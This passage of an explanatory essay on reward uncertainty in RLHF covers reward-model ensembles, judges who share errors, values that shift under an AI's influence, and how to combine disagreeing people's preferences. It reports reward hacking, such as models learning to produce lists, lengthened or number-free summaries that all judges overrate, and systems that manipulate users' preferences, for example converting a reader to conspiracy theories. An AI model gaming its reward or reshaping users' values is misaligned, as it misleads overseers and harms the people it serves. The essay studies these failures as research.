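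### Does representing uncertainty help?

An ordinary reward model may give two answers the same score of 8 when one resembles thousands of answers in its training data and the other resembles none, with no sign that the second score is a guess. Developers usually address this with an ensemble: they train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random settings, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

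Suppose five reward models all score one answer at 3, and score another at 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1. A system that uses the average score picks the second answer, by 4 to 3. A system that uses the lowest score picks the first, by 3 to 1. A system that subtracts half the variance from the average also picks the first, because the second answer's variance is 10.8, which lowers its score to −1.4, while the first answer's score stays at 3.

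Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules, using a gold model to judge quality. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of five improved final quality by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with mislabelled data. Using the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented any visible fall in quality, but averaging did not when data were mislabelled. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small divergence penalty to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

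The averaging rule did worst because averaging just produces another fixed reward. As with inverse reward design, the machine's caution has to come from a separate decision rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. If the possible scores of an answer follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², one Bayesian way of including the uncertainty gives the answer an effective score of μ + σ²/(2λ), where λ is the weight of the divergence penalty. This rule raises the scores of uncertain answers, so a system that represents its uncertainty perfectly can still favour the answers it understands least. A rule that guards against the worst plausible case lowers those scores instead, to μ − σ²/(2λ). With λ = 1, the disputed answer above would score 9.4 under the first rule and −1.4 under the second.

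A different approach measures how unfamiliar an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the internal activity of a reward model on typical answers to school maths problems. They subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward model's score, because the error is larger for unusual answers. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when the system chose among 512 answers.

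| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus unfamiliarity | Most familiar answer, no reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On school maths, the score using the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3 per cent with fewer candidates, so the penalty prevented most of the drop from that peak. But on the other two tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. Much of the benefit seems to come from favouring typical answers, which works when those answers are good.

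Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. They train it to predict the raters' choices while giving the lowest possible scores to the answers it would select. In summarising forum posts, this raised a best-of-n system's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. It also let them train a good model by reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty.

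*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model conservatively on stored data, by keeping it close to its starting point, may make it exploit the reward *more* when it later learns from new attempts.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between reward models is useful only if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained some ensembles whose members differed from the start of their training on general text, and others whose members differed only in the last stage. Summaries picked by the first kind of ensemble beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the second kind and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

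Even in the better ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, about half the answers from an assistant trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of those in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

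Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each give an answer 8, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 2 and all three have overrated it by 6.

They also use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If J judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

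J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ).

In one test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges, with a correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The formula implies that even an unlimited number of judges at that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one.

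More sophisticated ways of combining the judges hardly helped. Afrin and Shihab had panels choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The plain average of five judges picked a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time, and a rule that penalised disagreement did so 10.8 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Panels did slightly better than single judges. The language model writing the answers was very weak, so a stronger one might give a clearer result.

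Using judges from different companies isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from different model families, including the model itself. The model's accuracy in maths rose at first and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

These results fit the earlier ones on misspecification. An ensemble of reward models that have all learned to score lists too highly can assign high confidence to a wrong reward, as could the robot whose features left out decaf. Representing uncertainty delays overoptimisation, sometimes for as long as anyone has tested, but it protects only against mistakes that the system's uncertainty covers.

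None of these experiments tests Russell's full proposal, because the systems don't consult people when they are unsure. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes a little closer. It treats the reward as unknown and updates a probability distribution over it from a few examples supplied at the time of use. A user's new examples can therefore change the scores, but someone still has to supply them.

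### A fair test

Researchers could compare three ways of spending the same number of human comparisons:

- **Ordinary RLHF** uses them all at the start to train one reward model.
- **Cautious RLHF** uses them all at the start to train an ensemble and penalises disagreement.
- **Interactive RLHF** uses half at the start and spends the rest during training, some on answers the ensemble disagrees about and some on answers chosen at random.

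The random checks are essential because an error that every reward model shares causes no disagreement. Asking about disputed answers may not help at all. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

The researchers should also plant some errors in the first batch of comparisons, such as a bias towards lists or ratings made without seeing suppressed error messages. The final evaluation should use people with full records and plenty of time, or tasks with answers that a computer can check. It shouldn't rely on another reward model, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that one trained on the same comparisons could miss reward hacking. Precise guarantees would require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful bound on the error in their maths test would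 take about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they had 80.

If true quality kept rising under interactive RLHF after it had peaked under cautious RLHF, that would be strong evidence for Russell's view that uncertainty is valuable because it lets people keep informing the machine. If the two methods did equally well, developers could get most of the benefit from caution alone. If the planted errors remained under both, that would strengthen the case for limiting how hard any system optimises, and for an off switch that works regardless of what the system has learned.

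## Values that change and people who disagree

Reward uncertainty assumes that a true reward exists. In an assistance game, one person has one θ, which stays fixed throughout. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that real preferences are less settled. People like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. Hunger makes them less patient, and after a difficult choice they tend to value the chosen option more. Abstract values such as security and benevolence are steadier, though they also differ between generations.

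Technology is one of the things that change people's values. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported feeling better. A machine that learns what people want may therefore change what they want. Most machines also serve many people, who want different things.

### When the machine can change the reward

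*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A machine that assumed θ was fixed would treat her two requests as noisy evidence of a single preference, and might conclude that she mildly likes both healthy and unhealthy food.

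Carroll and colleagues instead let θ change. Their model is an MDP in which each action can affect the person as well as the world:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action).

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. The same event can have different scores under different values of θ, and the designers have to choose which score to use.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a system that adds up his ratings as they come gets −100 + 100 = 0 from two conspiracy theories, 100 from three and 2,800 from thirty. So if it plans at least three steps ahead, it converts him, because his later ratings more than make up for the first.

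A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob but not everyone. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which people rate highly at first, without accounting for the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Definition | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
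| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It converts Bob if it has three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It converts Bob even in one step, because the converted Bob approves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It can't help people to develop better than they would have alone |
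| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, which the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which version that is |
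| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

Ignoring later preferences doesn't stop a system from changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step as a poet at −10. The natural-shifts and privileged definitions can fail in the same way.

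Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF is closer to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, so training rewards answers that win them over. This is consistent with the manipulation that researchers have seen in models trained on user feedback.

The last definition, ParetoUD, is the most careful. For Bob it permits nothing except leaving him alone, since his present self objects to every conspiracy theory. That seems right, but the numbers could be identical if Bob were a reluctant pupil and the system made him practise the violin, which he hated at first and then loved. ParetoUD would then forbid the lessons too. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. A rule that uses only these numbers therefore cannot permit the violin lessons and forbid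 the conspiracy theories.

More data about Bob wouldn't help either, because in the model the system already knows all his possible reward functions and what would cause each. Russell treats the problem as open, asking in 2022 whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He implies that forbidding all influence on people's preferences isn't an answer, since infants have to get their adult preferences from somewhere.

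### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that machines will change people and try to say which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The machine maximises its estimate of a person's well-being under five conditions:

- Conflict between her layers of preference stays below a limit.
- At the end, she doesn't much regret what happened.
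- Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no machine.
- Her factual errors don't grow.
- When the machine is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

They offer this as a sketch and report no experiments, but the cases above are a fair test of it. The condition on factual errors protects Bob from false conspiracy theories and still permits the violin. This improves on ParetoUD because it considers whether Bob's beliefs are true as well as what he prefers.

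Alice's case is harder. Suppose her assistant never says anything false about fast food but gradually soothes her worries until she stops caring about her health. Her factual errors haven't grown, and she doesn't regret the outcome because, as under final reward, she judges it by the values the assistant gave her. Her layers of preference no longer conflict, and the formula measures only how much they conflict, not which one changed. If the assistant is sure of what she wants, only the limit on influence can stop it.

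That limit needs revision because it adds up, day by day, how far the person's preferences are from the baseline. Suppose a complete conversion is a distance of 1 and the total allowed is 5. A conversion that wears off after five days reaches the limit, but so does a lasting change of 0.02 after 250 days. A pupil who came to like music slightly more would therefore exceed the limit within a year. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at any one moment, which can prevent the conversion, but the pupil would still exceed the total.

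The formula also compares *average* preferences. A news feed that was equally likely to push a moderate reader to either political extreme would leave the average unchanged, so it would count as having no influence. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is a moral decision. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor, and they admit that "no machine" is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. They leave the baseline and all the limits for others to set. So someone must still judge which changes are good, but the proposal forces designers to write that judgement down.

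### Fifty-one people against forty-nine

Now suppose that nobody's preferences change, but people disagree. An option is worth +1 to each of 51 people and −10 to each of 49. In a vote against leaving things as they are, it wins by 51 to 49. The total is

51 × 1 − 49 × 10 = −439.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college.

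With the numbers above, if raters always choose what is better for them, a reward model scores "leave out the grants" log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 higher than "include them". A system that maximises the score then leaves the grants out for everybody. The comparisons would have been the same if each of the 49 had lost only 0.1, which would make the total +46.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average utility.

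They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. The result can then depend on which other answers are on the list. If the list gains two badly written answers that both mention the grants, the 51 put them last, while the 49 prefer even these to leaving the grants out.

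| Answer | Average share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves out the grants | 51% |
| Includes the grants, well written | 83% |
| Includes the grants, badly written | 50% |
| Includes the grants, very badly written | 16% |

The well-written answer about grants now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. If the 51 tried to prevent this by dishonestly ranking it last, the better of the two badly written answers would win, with 67 per cent.

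Raters' mistakes can make the result fairer, because people who feel strongly choose more consistently. If everyone is noisily rational with β = 1, people who gain 1 from leaving out the grants choose that answer 73 per cent of the time, and people who lose 10 almost never do. That answer wins only 37 per cent of comparisons with the well-written alternative, and its score is 0.52 lower. If the raters became more careful, with β above about 3.9, the majority would win again.

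*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much people lose when a system is trained for a "mythical" average user. It measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average the trained system delivers, and finds much better guarantees when choices are noisy than when they are error-free. But noisy choices show how strongly people feel only up to a point, because someone who would lose 10 from an option and someone who would lose 100 both almost never choose it. If 70 people gained 1 from an option and 30 lost 10, the total would be −230, and the option would still win 51 per cent of noisy comparisons.

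Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by learning a range of scores for each answer. Unlike the disagreement in an ensemble, this range doesn't shrink to nothing with more data, because it represents differences in how people judge. They tested the method on comparisons that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that used the bottom of each answer's range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Using the bottom of the range would protect the 49, but it would also let a few people with extreme views block almost anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

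### Why not ask people how much they care?

If a machine asked everyone for a number and added the numbers up, any of the 51 could say +1,000 and get their way.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an assistance game with several humans. The robot tries to maximise the total of their rewards, while each human tries to maximise her own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and the humans may have a reason to mislead the robot, whereas a human alone with the robot always has an interest in teaching it her true preferences.

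A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what designers can do about this. Suppose people care much less about what they do while the robot is learning than about what the robot does later. Then a fixed rule guarantees honest behaviour only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Rules that use chance do little better, because they have to pick at random between rules restricted in much the same ways. A simple vote between two options therefore gets honest answers, but it ignores how much people care, which is why the 49 lost.

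Misleading a robot is also easy in practice. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a fast method for finding the dishonest demonstration that most helps the person giving it, which generally means exaggerating how much they like or dislike something. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day.

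There is a way around the theorem, because people have less reason to lie when they have to live with their own choices. Fickinger and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which people take turns choosing an option for themselves. The robot sees what each person chooses but not how much they enjoy it, and then chooses for everyone.

Suppose three colleagues share a robot cook that makes whichever dish got the most votes and breaks ties at random. Ana votes for soup and Ben votes for curry. Carla values pasta at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. If she votes honestly for pasta, the three dishes tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for curry, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she votes for curry even though she prefers pasta.

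Now suppose people vote for a dish by eating it for one lunch, and the robot then cooks one lunch for everyone. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Carla, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she is honest and eats pasta. But if the robot cooks two lunches for each one she chooses, honesty is worth 1.17 and lying is worth 1.2, so she goes back to lying.

When votes have no consequences, a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to lie in some situation, given three people, three options and this voting rule. The share falls to a ninth when each person's own choice matters as much to her as the robot's. If people's own choices matter enough to them, nobody has a reason to lie under any voting rule, though the amount needed can be large. If no dish is worth more than 1 and each person's favourite beats her second choice by more than 0.1, Fickinger and colleagues can guarantee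 honesty once everyone has chosen more than 20 lunches for herself for each one the robot cooks.

This suits a robot that watches people do most of the work themselves, but it suits a highly capable machine much less well, since people would want the machine to do nearly everything. Even if Carla chooses honestly, her choice shows only her favourite dish, not how much she would mind the others. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot which learns only people's favourites can go on losing reward indefinitely. They can get a full ranking by not letting a person repeat a choice, but the total reward may still fall well short of the best possible, by a factor that can grow with the number of options.

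### Whose values count

Russell would add up everyone's preferences. In Noema, he says a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, for billions of people. An action that affected only Chinese people or only Americans would then reflect the values of the people it affected. An action that affected both groups would require a trade-off, whoever made the decision.

As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, the usual technical argument for adding people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the machine maximise expected utility, that they all have the same beliefs, and that the machine goes along with any preference that everyone shares. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices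 but makes her count ten times as much, so the −439 depends on the assumption that a 1 means the same for everyone.

Russell doesn't count every preference. In his 2019 slides, he would "zero out" sadism, pride and envy, the preferences that make someone better off because another person is worse off. If the 49 object to the option only because they envy the 51, their −10 becomes 0 and the total is +51. The machine therefore has to determine why they object, and a person who opposes a neighbour's extension may be envious or may just like the view. Zeroing out these preferences is a moral rule that Russell adds to his first principle, rather than a discovery about preferences, and many people would agree with it. In 2022 he still listed evil individuals and goods valued for their relative status among the open problems.

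Other philosophers reject the idea of adding up preferences. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, blames an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists for the influence of preference-based utilitarianism. He starts instead from what makes a life flourish and what people owe one another.

Agreement-based approaches aim for options that everyone could accept. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the sum of people's gains with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Suppose plan X gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and plan Y gives them 4 each. X has the larger sum, 10 to 8, but Y has the larger product, 16 to 9, because multiplying favours whoever gains least. If gains are measured against having no agreement, anyone who would lose can refuse, so the 49 would block the option. But one person who stood to lose 1 could also block a plan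 that gave 99 others 10 each, unless they compensated her. ParetoUD is too cautious in the same way, with one person's possible selves in place of different people.

The product also needs information that comparisons don't provide. If the second person would have been worse off without an agreement, so that her gains were all 5 higher, X would win by 54 to 36, even though she would rank the plans exactly as before. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a form of weighted sum is the only way of combining rewards that gives the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data. That is a good reason for an engineer to use a sum, but not a reason to think the sum is fair.

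A machine might avoid combining people's values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into groups and learn a policy for each. People compare two courses of action and say which better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the algorithm learns a shared account of what each value means and how much weight each group gives it.

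Tests of the algorithm used simulated people in two small worlds. In one, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives above all else, and the algorithm predicted 97 per cent of their overall preferences, compared with 92 per cent for an earlier method. In the other, 28 drivers weighed speed of arrival, safety and comfort, and the algorithm predicted 91 per cent, compared with 89.

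The drivers had 14 different sets of weights, but the algorithm sorted them into only four to six groups, so people with unusual values had to share a policy with others. The algorithm also relies on people nearly agreeing on what each value means, which may be true of comfort but is much less likely for fairness. Separate policies work only where people can live with separate results. They can work for how each passenger's car drives, but not for a street's speed limit, which has to be the same for everyone.

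### What more data could settle

| Source of the disagreement | Would more data help? |
| --- | --- |
| The machine doesn't know whom it is serving | Yes, if it can treat people differently |
| People expect different consequences | Often |
| Some people care more than others | Partly, if they have a reason to be honest |
| People disagree about whose interests, or which of a person's selves, should count | No |

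The Pell Grant case falls mostly in the first row. A chatbot that asked students about their family's income could tell only the poorer ones about grants.

Disagreements about consequences raise a less obvious problem. Russell and two colleagues, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, showed that when people hold different beliefs, the best deal they could all accept in advance gives more weight to those whose predictions come true. Suppose two residents start with equal weight, and one thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new road will cut traffic while the other thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If traffic falls, their weights become 75 and 25 per cent. Both would have agreed to this beforehand, since each expected to be right. But the resident who predicted badly then counts for less in later decisions too.

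Researchers could measure how much disagreement belongs in each row. They could collect comparisons from many raters, train a model to predict a range of scores, and then give it facts about the raters, such as income or age. If the ranges shrank, some of the disagreement came from missing information about the raters. Researchers could then show the raters the same evidence about consequences and count how many changed their answers. The remaining disagreement would come from differences in values or in how much people care.

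To study changing preferences, researchers could give randomly chosen people an assistant for a year and ask everyone beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome. If people with the assistant want much the same things at the end as people without it, designers could reasonably treat the reward as fixed for that kind of assistant. If they want different things, their earlier answers would show which changes they had said they would welcome, but not whether they were better judges before the year or after it.
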